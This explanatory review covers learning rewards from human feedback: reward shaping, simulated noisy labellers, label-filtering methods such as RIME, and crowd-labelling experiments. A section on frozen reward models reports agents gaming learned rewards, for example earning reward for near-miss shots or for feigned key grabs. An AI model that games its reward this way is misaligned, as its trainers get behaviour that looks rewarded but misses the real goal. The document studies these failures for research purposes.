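People also change their standards as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers rated the same mediocre step by a virtual dog on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly but −18.3 if it had already been behaving at that level, so no fixed reward can reproduce both ratings. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats such feedback as information about the learner's current policy rather than as a reward to add up.

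Neither dog experiment used comparisons. Comparisons avoid part of the problem because the labeller judges two clips against each other, but they did not prevent the loop in Pong and Breakout.

Ng and colleagues had already worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns every situation a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pays the agent for changes in it. Leaving out the discount that most algorithms apply to later rewards, the rule is

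$$\text{bonus} = \Phi(\text{new situation}) - \Phi(\text{old situation})$$

An agent that returns to where it started gains nothing from this bonus, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. The bonus therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, while any other kind of bonus can change it in some tasks.

Rewarding every hit in Pong breaks the rule because the agent gains reward from an easy hit but doesn't lose enough for the miss that made it possible. Penalising deaths breaks it in the other direction because the agent loses reward when it dies and gets none back when its next life begins.

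In Enduro, by contrast, being passed counted as bad under the 2017 instructions, so an agent could not easily gain by letting a car pass and then overtaking it again. The Ant instructions also violate the rule because they ranked posture above speed, but speed still decided between two clips if the robot was upright in both. Judging clips of Montezuma's Revenge by whether the agent stays alive also produces ties, but hardly any clip contains a reward that could break them.

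Helpful shaping therefore either cancels out when the agent undoes its progress or stops affecting the agent's choices once it has met the condition, so the real goal still determines which behaviour earns the most reward. Shaping also helps only when there is a problem for it to fix, such as the poor exploration in Enduro in 2017. The 2018 agents already had demonstrations to guide them, and Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration more consistently than people's attempts at shaping.

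Some human labels may meet the formal condition by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that the sum of rewards in a clip describes people's choices poorly, and considers a labeller who judges how far each action falls short of the best one available. The usual training method then learns this shortfall and treats it as a reward. When actions have predictable results, the shortfall equals the true reward plus a bonus of the safe kind, with Φ set to the reward still obtainable from each situation. If learned perfectly, it would leave the best policy unchanged. A labeller who judged Pong this way would mark down the deliberate miss, but only if they understood the game well enough to see how much reward it lost.

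### Training against a frozen reward model

The plots of learned against true reward covered only the behaviour of one trained agent. To test a different agent, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best full-schedule run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was clearly over-optimising the learned reward, which kept rising while the game score collapsed.

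According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent in Hero collected reward for shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model gave reward for a move that looked like grabbing the key, before the agent had grabbed it. In Private Eye, it gave reward for actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't.

This could happen even if the labels were correct. The frozen models almost certainly came from oracle-labelled runs, because choosing the best run requires more than one run. Each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, so the reward model has to infer which frames to credit. If the agent picked up the key every time it approached, a model that rewards the approach fits the labels as well as one that rewards picking up the key. The difference appears only when a new agent repeatedly approaches the key without reaching it.

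The ordinary training loop soon corrects such behaviour. Once near misses become common, they appear in the clips sent for labelling, the oracle gives them no credit, and the next update of the reward model lowers their value. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the problem persisted only when they froze the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reproduces the result, still calls it an open question whether improving the reward model can prevent such exploits in practice.

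New labels can stop an agent exploiting a flawed reward model only if the labeller objects to the behaviour. Contractors kept labelling throughout the Pong and Breakout runs, but the reward models still gave more reward for hitting the ball than for scoring points, because the contractors favoured hits too. Their six-hour schedule also gave an agent 1.2 million steps to exploit an error before anyone could correct it.

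In later work on language models, repeated labelling was a less complete fix. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and retraining, with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but the gains diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Training on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, which included using only the newest labels. The 2018 Atari system had also kept every label, unlike the 2017 one.

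## Simulated teachers with built-in errors

Ibarz and colleagues made an oracle err at random, which gave an otherwise perfect labeller one human weakness. Other researchers have built simulated teachers with different weaknesses, such as a short memory or a refusal to choose between similar clips. Results from these teachers apply to people only if the built-in errors resemble real ones.

### Right, wrong and silence

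*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) simulates a trainer who labels an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". The trainer responds to each action with probability L, and its label is correct with probability C. Policy shaping treats these labels as evidence about which action is best, whereas earlier methods turned them into rewards.

Let d be the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones for a given action in a given situation. If the action was as likely to be good as bad beforehand, the chance that it is good is now

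$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the trainer is right only 55% of the time, the same two signals give 60%. The agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has worked out from its own experience, so a less reliable trainer has less influence. The full method also assumes each situation has only one best action, so a "right" for one action counts against the others.

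Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the trainer responded to half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, agents in both games learned faster than they did without a trainer. When it responded to every action but was right only 55% of the time, policy shaping did about as well as no trainer. Three rival methods that converted the signals into rewards did worse than no trainer in Pac-Man. (The results table swaps the settings for this case and for infrequent feedback, but the text makes clear which is which.)

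The agent needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the signals almost useless, while an estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games. However, the researchers warn that overestimating C can produce a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

The formula treats every signal as independent evidence. If a trainer misunderstands a good action and calls it wrong four times, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 gives the action a 0.4% chance of being good. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

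In a test of the method, 26 volunteers from a university campus watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. A program called the oracle judged the same moves. It had learned one way of winning and approved a move only if it would have made the same move itself, whereas the oracles in earlier sections read the true reward.

| Source of the signals | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
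|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's signals raised the average score by 18 points on each board, while people's signals raised it by 36 on one and 59 on the other. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people did better because they approved of several ways of winning, whereas the oracle marked down every way but its own. The experiment therefore shows how using a narrowly built oracle can lead researchers to underestimate human teachers. An oracle that approved any winning move would have been harder to beat.

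People gave no signal for 30% of moves on average. Telling them that the agent would take silence as approval lowered the scores to roughly the oracle's level. Yet when the agent did take silence as approval, it learned better, even from people who had been told that silence meant the opposite. This may be due more to the videos than to the people. The recorded play was better than random, so an agent told that every move was good also did better than one told that every move was bad.

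### Six teachers for comparing clips

*B-Pref* simulates teachers who make errors in preference labels, as Griffith and colleagues did for labels of right and wrong. Lee and colleagues wrote its simulated teacher as a single program that has five settings and judges a pair of segments in four steps.

1. It adds up the true reward in each segment. If even the higher total is below a skip threshold, it gives no label, like a person who sees nothing worth choosing.
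2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a segment at random, with the better one more likely to win.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The third step uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (S_A - S_B)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

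Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step t of a segment with H steps. The parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment, from chance at β = 0 to certainty as β grows without limit. The parameter γ sets how much weight the teacher gives to earlier steps. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, and at γ = 0.9 each step counts 10% less than the one after it.

Each of the six teachers is the oracle with at most one setting changed. Suppose segment A earns rewards of 3, 0 and 0 over three steps, and segment B earns 0, 0 and 2.5.

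| Teacher | Setting changed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Probabilistic | β = 1 | A, 62% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A, 90% of the time |
| Short memory | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Tie | Tie threshold above 0 | Tie, if the threshold is above 0.5 |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | No label, if the threshold is above 3 |

The short-memory teacher picks B. A's reward of 3 came two steps before the end, so the teacher counts it as 3 × 0.81, or 2.43, which is less than the 2.5 B received at the last step. The real segments have 25 or 50 steps. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps have 65% of the weight and the first step has almost none.

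Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per segment, so they rise as the agent improves. The tie teacher would call A and B equal once that average exceeded 5, and the skip teacher would reject the pair once it exceeded 30.

Lee and colleagues chose moving thresholds because the size of the rewards varies from task to task, but they did not rescale β similarly. At β = 1, the probabilistic teacher picks the better of two segments 62% of the time if their totals differ by 0.5, and 99% of the time if they differ by 5. The same β can therefore produce an error-prone teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another.

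The mistake teacher makes random errors. The probabilistic teacher is inconsistent, mostly on close pairs. The short-memory teacher is consistently biased towards late reward.

### Wrong labels hurt, but ties and skips can help

The researchers tried the teachers on four simulated tasks: a two-legged Walker, a four-legged Quadruped, and a robot arm that has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They used two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, with ten runs of each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it asks for any labels, and rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes.

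PEBBLE did better on most tasks, particularly with the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, tie and skip teachers but often poorly with the mistake and probabilistic ones. In the 2018 Atari experiments, random errors at a similar rate did little harm in most games. The Atari agents also learned from an expert's demonstrations, which may have made them less dependent on the labels.

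On Quadruped, the tie and skip teachers were more useful than the oracle. A later study, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, gives figures for PEBBLE, averaged over five runs:

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Hammering, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 37% |
| Tie | 931 | 743 | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 55% |
| Short memory | 763 | 623 | 48% |

Individual runs varied so much that some of these gaps could be due to chance, and another method in the same study did slightly worse on Quadruped with ties and skips than with the oracle. Still, ties could plausibly help because they pull the scores of two almost equal segments together, while the oracle's labels push them apart. A tie is also the only label that gives any information about the size of a difference. Real crowd workers mark ties too, though not by comparing reward totals.

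Simulating a teacher with short memory, who judges a segment mainly by its end, hurt PEBBLE on Walker but not on Quadruped. A walking robot earns reward fairly steadily, so the end of a segment usually resembles the rest, and this bias should seldom change which segment the teacher prefers. It would matter more in tasks where a segment can start badly and still end well.

### RIME: finding the wrong labels

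Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for the mistake teacher because earlier results suggested that this teacher did the most damage. RIME adds a warm start and a filter to PEBBLE.

1. PEBBLE's agent begins by exploring, and earns a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. RIME also trains the reward model to predict this bonus, so the model does not start from random values when labelling begins. This is the warm start.
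2. After each batch of labels, the system calculates the loss for every label collected so far. The more a label contradicts the reward model's prediction, the higher its loss.
3. It keeps the labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. It reverses any label with a loss above 6.9, which means that the model gave the labelled choice less than one chance in a thousand.
5. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels and leaves out the rest. At the next update it assesses every label again.

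The lower threshold is based on the assumption that the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%. A wrong label is the opposite of the correct one, so the model gives it at most 10%. Correct labels then have a loss of at most 0.11 and wrong labels a loss of at least 2.3, which makes them easy to separate.

In practice the two groups overlap, because the agent keeps producing behaviour that the reward model has not seen. RIME therefore uses a threshold that moves:

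$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + w s$$

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The first two terms approximate the lowest loss that a wrong label could have. The last term is an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour, and its weight w falls from 3 to 1 during training. The threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker, where the system then dropped labels that the model gave less than a 38% chance, and at 0.71 on the button task, where the cutoff was 49%.

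The next table compares RIME with PEBBLE as the error rate rises and the number of labels stays the same. Each cell lists RIME first. The results are true reward for the first two tasks and success rates for the last two.

| Task and number of labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 |
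| Button, 10,000 | 99.9% / 93.1% | 92.2% / 21.6% | 38.8% / 17.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5% / 36.6% | 41.2% / 20.0% | 1.8% / 15.7% |

RIME helped most at a 20% error rate. At 30% it was no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and probably worse on Hammer. The study's main results look better partly because Cheng and colleagues supplied more labels at the higher error rates. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised RIME's score to 741 on Walker and 301 on Quadruped, and its success rate on the button task to 80%. PEBBLE gained nearly as much from the extra labels on Walker, but much less on the other two tasks.

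The warm start and the filter helped much more together than separately. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, 30% of them wrong, PEBBLE alone scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised the score to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741. The filter relies on the reward model's predictions, so it is of little use until those predictions are reasonably good.

Random errors should average out with enough labels, but RIME's results at high error rates show how slowly this can happen. By the information measure applied earlier to the 2017 labels, 10,000 labels with 40% wrong carry about 290 bits, slightly more than 500 labels with 10% wrong. Yet RIME scored 555 on Walker with the larger set and 909 with the smaller one. This may be because a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

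### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with real non-experts. They asked five students who had not studied robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips. The students knew only the goal. Each gave 100 labels to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE, with the two sets of clips shuffled together so that the students could not tell which method they were teaching. The labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including waiting time.

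Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This is surprising if the 40% were random errors. One hundred such labels would carry about as much information as three perfect ones, and RIME did poorly on the simulated Cheetah with 1,000 labels at that error rate. Most of the students' disagreements were therefore probably not random. Some may have been over pairs where neither clip came close to a backflip, so the choice hardly mattered. In others, the student may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts who wrote the reward. The study does not report which pairs the students got wrong.

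The result is good evidence that untrained people can teach this task with very few labels. It is weaker evidence that filtering out random errors made this possible, because RIME also had the warm start, which helps most when labels are scarce.

### Simulating more than comparisons

People can teach in other ways than by comparing clips. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten robot and driving environments:

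- a rating of one segment from 1 to 10
- a comparison of two segments
- a demonstration of good behaviour
- a correction, which replaces a segment with a better one
- a description, which gives a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- a comparison of two such groups

The ratings, comparisons and descriptions came from the true reward. The demonstrations and corrections came from policies that had already learned the task. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind, using 10,000 examples, and then trained a policy on each reward model.

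Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations worked best for the Swimmer robot. Added errors reduced performance least with descriptions, and more with ratings and comparisons. Metz and colleagues conclude that comparisons are favoured more than they should be.

No people took part, and the simulation favours descriptions. The simulated teacher scores a group of situations by averaging the true reward over the group, with whatever error the researchers add. A person would have to understand what the situations had in common and score them consistently, and the researchers concede that such feedback would be hard to collect. The simulation also favours demonstrations, because they come from a skilled policy, whereas many labellers could not perform the task.

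The study simulates errors in comparisons by adding random noise to the true reward before comparing two segments. This is more realistic than flipping labels at a fixed rate, because the noise changes the winner mainly when the segments have similar rewards. If the noise in each total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a pair whose totals differ by 0.5 gets the wrong label 36% of the time, and a pair whose totals differ by 3 gets the wrong label less than 2% of the time.

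A little noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections, even though it made the reward model less accurate. A reward model's accuracy was generally a poor predictor of how well the policy did. On the Humanoid robot, policies did well with reward models that tracked the true reward only loosely, while on Ant they did badly with models that tracked it closely. Researchers who measure only how errors affect the reward model may therefore misjudge their effect on behaviour.

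### How realistic the errors are

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists three differences between oracle and human labels: the form of the judgement, the number of labels researchers can collect, and noise. Most simulated teachers model only the noise.

*B-Pref* changes one setting at a time, which shows the effect of each error but does not describe any particular person. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and note that users can combine the settings. Combining them can change the labels considerably. A teacher with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 would choose segment A in the earlier example 49% of the time, so its labels for that pair would be almost useless.

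Human memory is selective as well as prone to fading. Early and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. They built reward models that carry information forward through a segment, and tested them on tasks where the reward depends on earlier events, such as whether the agent has picked up a key. On nearly every measure in four such tasks, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before their best model did as badly as a memoryless model trained on correct labels. These labels were scores for whole segments, not comparisons, and the tasks were designed to require memory. Even so, a wrong assumption about how a labeller judges can harm a reward model as much as many random labelling errors.

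The mistake teacher mislabels 10% of pairs, whether they are obvious or close. People presumably err more on close pairs, and training systems tend to select those pairs for labelling. When Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, the tie teacher labelled more pairs equal than it did under random selection, yet the agents learned better. With human labellers, the same selection method would probably raise the error rate.

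Li and colleagues tested RIME with simulated teachers whose errors depended on the clips. Some teachers erred on pairs of similar clips, some on pairs to which the reward model gave similar scores, and some on pairs that were similar in both ways. The table gives RIME's average true reward over five runs when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
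| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with similar predicted scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Both criteria combined | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors that depended on the clips did more harm than random ones on Cheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker. Small differences in the table mean little, because scores varied widely between runs and RIME scored only 363 on Walker with random errors, about half of what Cheng and colleagues reported in what seems to be the same set-up.

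RIME's thresholds help explain why errors on uncertain pairs are hard to catch. If the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, either label has a loss of 0.69. The lower threshold settled above that value on both Walker and the button task, so the filter would keep the label whether it was right or wrong. RIME can detect a wrong label only when the reward model already gives one segment a fairly high probability of being preferred.

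Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the tests on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. With four methods in the comparison, each would fail to come first 75% of the time on average. RIME therefore came first more often than average on Walker and Quadruped, and much less often on Cheetah, where it had shown no advantage over PEBBLE even with random errors. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat these results as a failure of filtering.

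Mistakes on close pairs can also do little harm. If two clips are almost equally good, preferring the wrong one adds little error to the reward model. In a pole-balancing task, an agent learned reasonably well from a small vision-language model that mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images, but failed completely with random errors at the same rate. An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a labeller. Li and colleagues did not test people, and they leave it to future studies to measure how often non-experts make these kinds of error.

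Cheng and colleagues argue that a method that works with several simulated teachers is more likely to work with real ones, though they too call for more realistic errors. Their argument is reasonable for accidental mistakes and for choices between nearly equal options, but much weaker for misunderstandings that many people share and for labellers who want something other than the benchmark's reward, as the contractors did in Pong and Breakout. None of the six *B-Pref* teachers has a goal that differs from the benchmark's reward.

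A filter like RIME's could make a shared misunderstanding worse. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer a walking robot's shuffle to its proper stride because the shuffle looks steadier on video. The reward model learns to give the shuffle a 90% chance of being preferred, so each correct label has a loss of 2.3. Once the threshold has settled, the system drops those labels as mistakes, and training on the rest raises the shuffle's probability further. If the stride's probability falls below one in a thousand, the system reverses the correct labels to favour the shuffle.

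## Fifty crowd workers on every pair of clips

In 2024, Metcalf and colleagues at Apple tested whether results with an oracle carry over to people by training the same simulated robot on an oracle's labels and on labels from a large crowd. The two kinds of label produced equally good policies until the last round of labelling, after which the oracle-trained policies performed better.

### The design

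The robot was the two-legged Walker, and its tasks were to stand, walk and run. For each task the researchers compared three policies, one trained on the true reward, one on oracle labels and one on crowd labels. They trained every policy with the same learning algorithm for 500,000 steps. Labelling took place in ten rounds, the first at step 10,000 and the last at step 190,000.

In each round, the system picked 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged every pair. They had a written description of the task and could prefer either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. Pairs with a majority of "cannot tell" answers, at most 27 in a round, were discarded, and the reward model was trained on 100 of the remaining pairs.

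In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. The only stated requirement was that they could read English. At the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds a judgement, the work would take 230 to 390 hours.

Each result is an average over ten runs, and each run drew its own 100 pairs from the same crowd-labelled set. Any two runs had about half their labels in common, so the spread between runs understates how much the results would change with a new crowd.

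A majority vote of 50 workers also gives a much less noisy label than most projects can afford. The experiment compares an oracle with the crowd's collective opinion, and an individual labeller would do worse than the crowd.

### Level until the labelling stopped

The table gives normalised returns. The researchers compared policies at the same point in training and averaged the results over each period.

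| Task | Crowd, up to the last round | Oracle, up to the last round | Crowd, afterwards | Oracle, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The gap on standing is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs, but the gap on running is small enough that it might have disappeared with different crowd workers.

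Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people could no longer guide the policy once its behaviour came close to the target, and that the crowd's reward models then generalised poorly. However, everyone stopped labelling after the last round, so each policy trained on a frozen reward model for the remaining 310,000 steps. Atari agents exploited reward model errors under the same condition in 2018. The late labels may have been poor, or they may have been adequate but left errors that further rounds would have corrected. Having the oracle label only the last few rounds, or having the crowd continue, would have distinguished between these explanations.

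The researchers conclude that oracles are good enough for developing methods, but warn about performance late in training. That conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence. Oracles are mainly used to find out which of several methods is best, and this study trained only one, so it does not show whether a crowd would rank methods in the same order as an oracle.

### The first round, on identical clips

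In the first round, every policy explored without labels and produced the same clips. After that, the policies behaved differently, so their clips differed too. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained reward models on first-round labels alone, then trained each policy for 20,000 steps.

| Task | Crowd | Oracle | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
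| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

The crowd did better on all three tasks. A normalised return of 1.01 means only that the robot did as well as one trained briefly on the true reward, not that it could run. The study gives no spread for these figures, so the difference on running could be due to chance.

The crowd's labels did not have to match the oracle's to be useful. They matched least on running, where the two policies were closest, and most on walking, where the crowd's policy had its biggest lead. Ties also lower the match rates, because the oracle never called one and every tie from the crowd therefore counts as a mismatch. If the crowd had called ties on a quarter of the running pairs, for example, a match rate of 58% across all running pairs would mean 77% on the pairs where people preferred one clip.

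### Ties, similar clips and different goals

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early advantage to ties and weak preferences. An untrained robot mostly flails, so an oracle has to rank two nearly worthless clips by a tiny difference. Ties also helped on some tasks in the *B-Pref* simulations. But the researchers did not test this explanation, either by removing the crowd's ties or by letting the oracle call some. The reward model learned from the majority answer, so a pair that split 26 to 24 got the same label as one that split 50 to 0, and weak preferences could have mattered only by producing ties.

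They also did not test their explanation for the late gap, which is that people struggle to choose between two good clips. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, came closer by choosing pairs according to the difference in true reward between the clips. For walking, the differences were 30, 10 and 1. As the difference shrank, labellers skipped more pairs and contradicted the true reward more often. The authors did the labelling themselves and judged few pairs.

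*CLARIFY* is also a method for picking pairs that people can tell apart. The researchers compared it with one that picks pairs on which reward models disagree, as the Apple system did. With 100 human labels per run on the walking task, labelling accuracy was 87% with *CLARIFY* and 67% with the other method, and the policies scored 421 and 266 respectively. Each method had only three runs, but the result suggests that part of the late difficulty comes from the choice of pairs.

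Similarity between clips does not explain the standing result well. In the last rounds, the crowd's labels matched the oracle's less often on walking but slightly more often on standing and running. Yet standing had by far the biggest gap. People may have been content with a posture that earns only 60% of the available true reward. This is a guess, but people do sometimes prefer the clip with less reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs in which most of five volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen showed both scores.

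The true reward can also describe the task loosely. The robot that the crowd taught to walk actually ran, since both its feet left the ground, and it still averaged 0.80 after the last round.

### Agreement rose as the policy fell behind

Because 50 people judged every pair, Metcalf and colleagues could measure how far they agreed. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

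$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the probability that two randomly chosen labellers gave the same answer for a pair of clips. $P_e$ is the probability that they would match if each answered at random, choosing each of the four answers as often as the crowd did overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose that 40% of all answers favour the left clip, 40% favour the right clip, 15% are ties and 5% are "cannot tell". Two people answering at random in these proportions would match 34.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.1 would mean that two workers match 41% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean 64%.

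Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round, when the crowd taught better than the oracle, to 0.45 in the last, just before the crowd's policies fell behind. (Low agreement is also common in chat data, where *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two screened experts differed on half of the items.) The researchers argue that labelling became harder as the robot improved, which is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion, that rising agreement suggests it became easier, perhaps because one clip was more often clearly better. Both could be true if people easily agreed on something that the true reward does not measure.

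A large crowd can give good labels even when kappa is low. With only two equally common answers, kappa would be 0.1 if each worker were right 66% of the time and made independent mistakes. The majority of 50 such workers would be right 99% of the time. The real majority matched the oracle on only 58% to 75% of first-round pairs, so independent mistakes probably explain little of the mismatch. More likely causes are ties, very close pairs and a standard that the crowd shared but the oracle did not.

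The researchers also tried training only on pairs with high agreement. They sorted the first-round pairs by how strongly people agreed and compared the bottom 100, a random 100 and the top 100.

| Pairs used for training | Run | Walk | Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 100 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Random 100 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Top 100 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst policies on every task. Pairs with the highest agreement did worse than randomly chosen pairs on standing and much worse on walking, and their gain on running was within a standard deviation. One likely reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, and a reward model trained only on those learns little about finer differences. The contrast between the two groups was also mild, because only 173 pairs were usable and the 100 with the highest agreement shared 27 pairs with the 100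 with the lowest.

### What a majority vote can remove

If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 50 labellers, the figure is over 99%. For a majority vote to help this much, each labeller must do better than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated, as set out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). If all five labellers misunderstand the same 30% of pairs, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single labeller.

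Most crowds fall somewhere between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a crowd is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

In this formula, n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. If γ is 0.1, 50 voters are worth about 8.5 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that above ten.

The kind of shared influence matters as well as its size. Suppose poor video lowers everyone's accuracy on some pairs from 80% to 60%. With enough voters, the majority will still almost always be right. But if a misleading camera angle lowers accuracy to 40%, a single labeller is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of 50 is wrong more than 90% of the time. Voting then makes the labels worse, while the near-unanimity of a bigger crowd makes them look more trustworthy.

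Language models are an extreme example. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Voting also uses up labels that could have covered more pairs. A label that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits by the information measure applied earlier to the 2017 labels, so five of them on five different pairs carry 0.59 bits. The majority label from five people judging one pair carries only 0.36 bits. Spreading the labels out should therefore be more efficient when errors are random, provided that the training method can handle more wrong labels. The experiments with RIME suggest that neural networks often learn poorly from them.

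### Estimating who is reliable

A plain vote gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights each vote by the labeller's reliability, which it estimates from how often labellers agree with each other, without knowing any of the right answers.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Cho 60%, their errors are independent, and either clip is equally likely to be the better one. Ana and Ben will agree on 66% of pairs, Ana and Cho on 58%, and Ben and Cho on 54%. An observer who sees only these agreement rates can work backwards:

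1. Subtract the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement for each couple. The results are 0.32 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cho, and 0.08 for Ben and Cho.
2. If errors are independent, each result is the product of two people's scores, where a score is twice the person's accuracy minus 1.
3. Ana's score squared is therefore 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08, or 0.64. Her score is 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The same method gives Ben a score of 0.4 and Cho a score of 0.2.

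Weighting the votes by these scores lets Ana outvote the other two, so the combined label is right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a plain majority vote.

*Crowd-PrefRL* makes a similar calculation for a whole crowd. It uses the leading eigenvector of the labellers' covariance matrix, which is roughly the set of scores whose products best reproduce the pattern of agreement. The label is then

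$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is +1 or −1, depending on which clip labeller i prefers, and $v_i$ is that labeller's weight.

The agreement rates would be the same if Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 30% and Cho 40%. The method therefore has to assume that most people are right more often than not.

Chhan and colleagues tested the weighted vote on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 labellers, most of whom erred on 15% to 40% of pairs. It beat the plain majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than four percentage points, and did best when the labellers varied most in reliability. It was also nearly always more accurate than the best individual labeller.

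The weighted vote produced better policies on all three robot tasks in a crowd where it had a four-point advantage, and it came close to the oracle on two of them. Most of this benefit disappeared in a crowd where the advantage was negligible. These results are averages that exclude the best two and worst two of ten runs.

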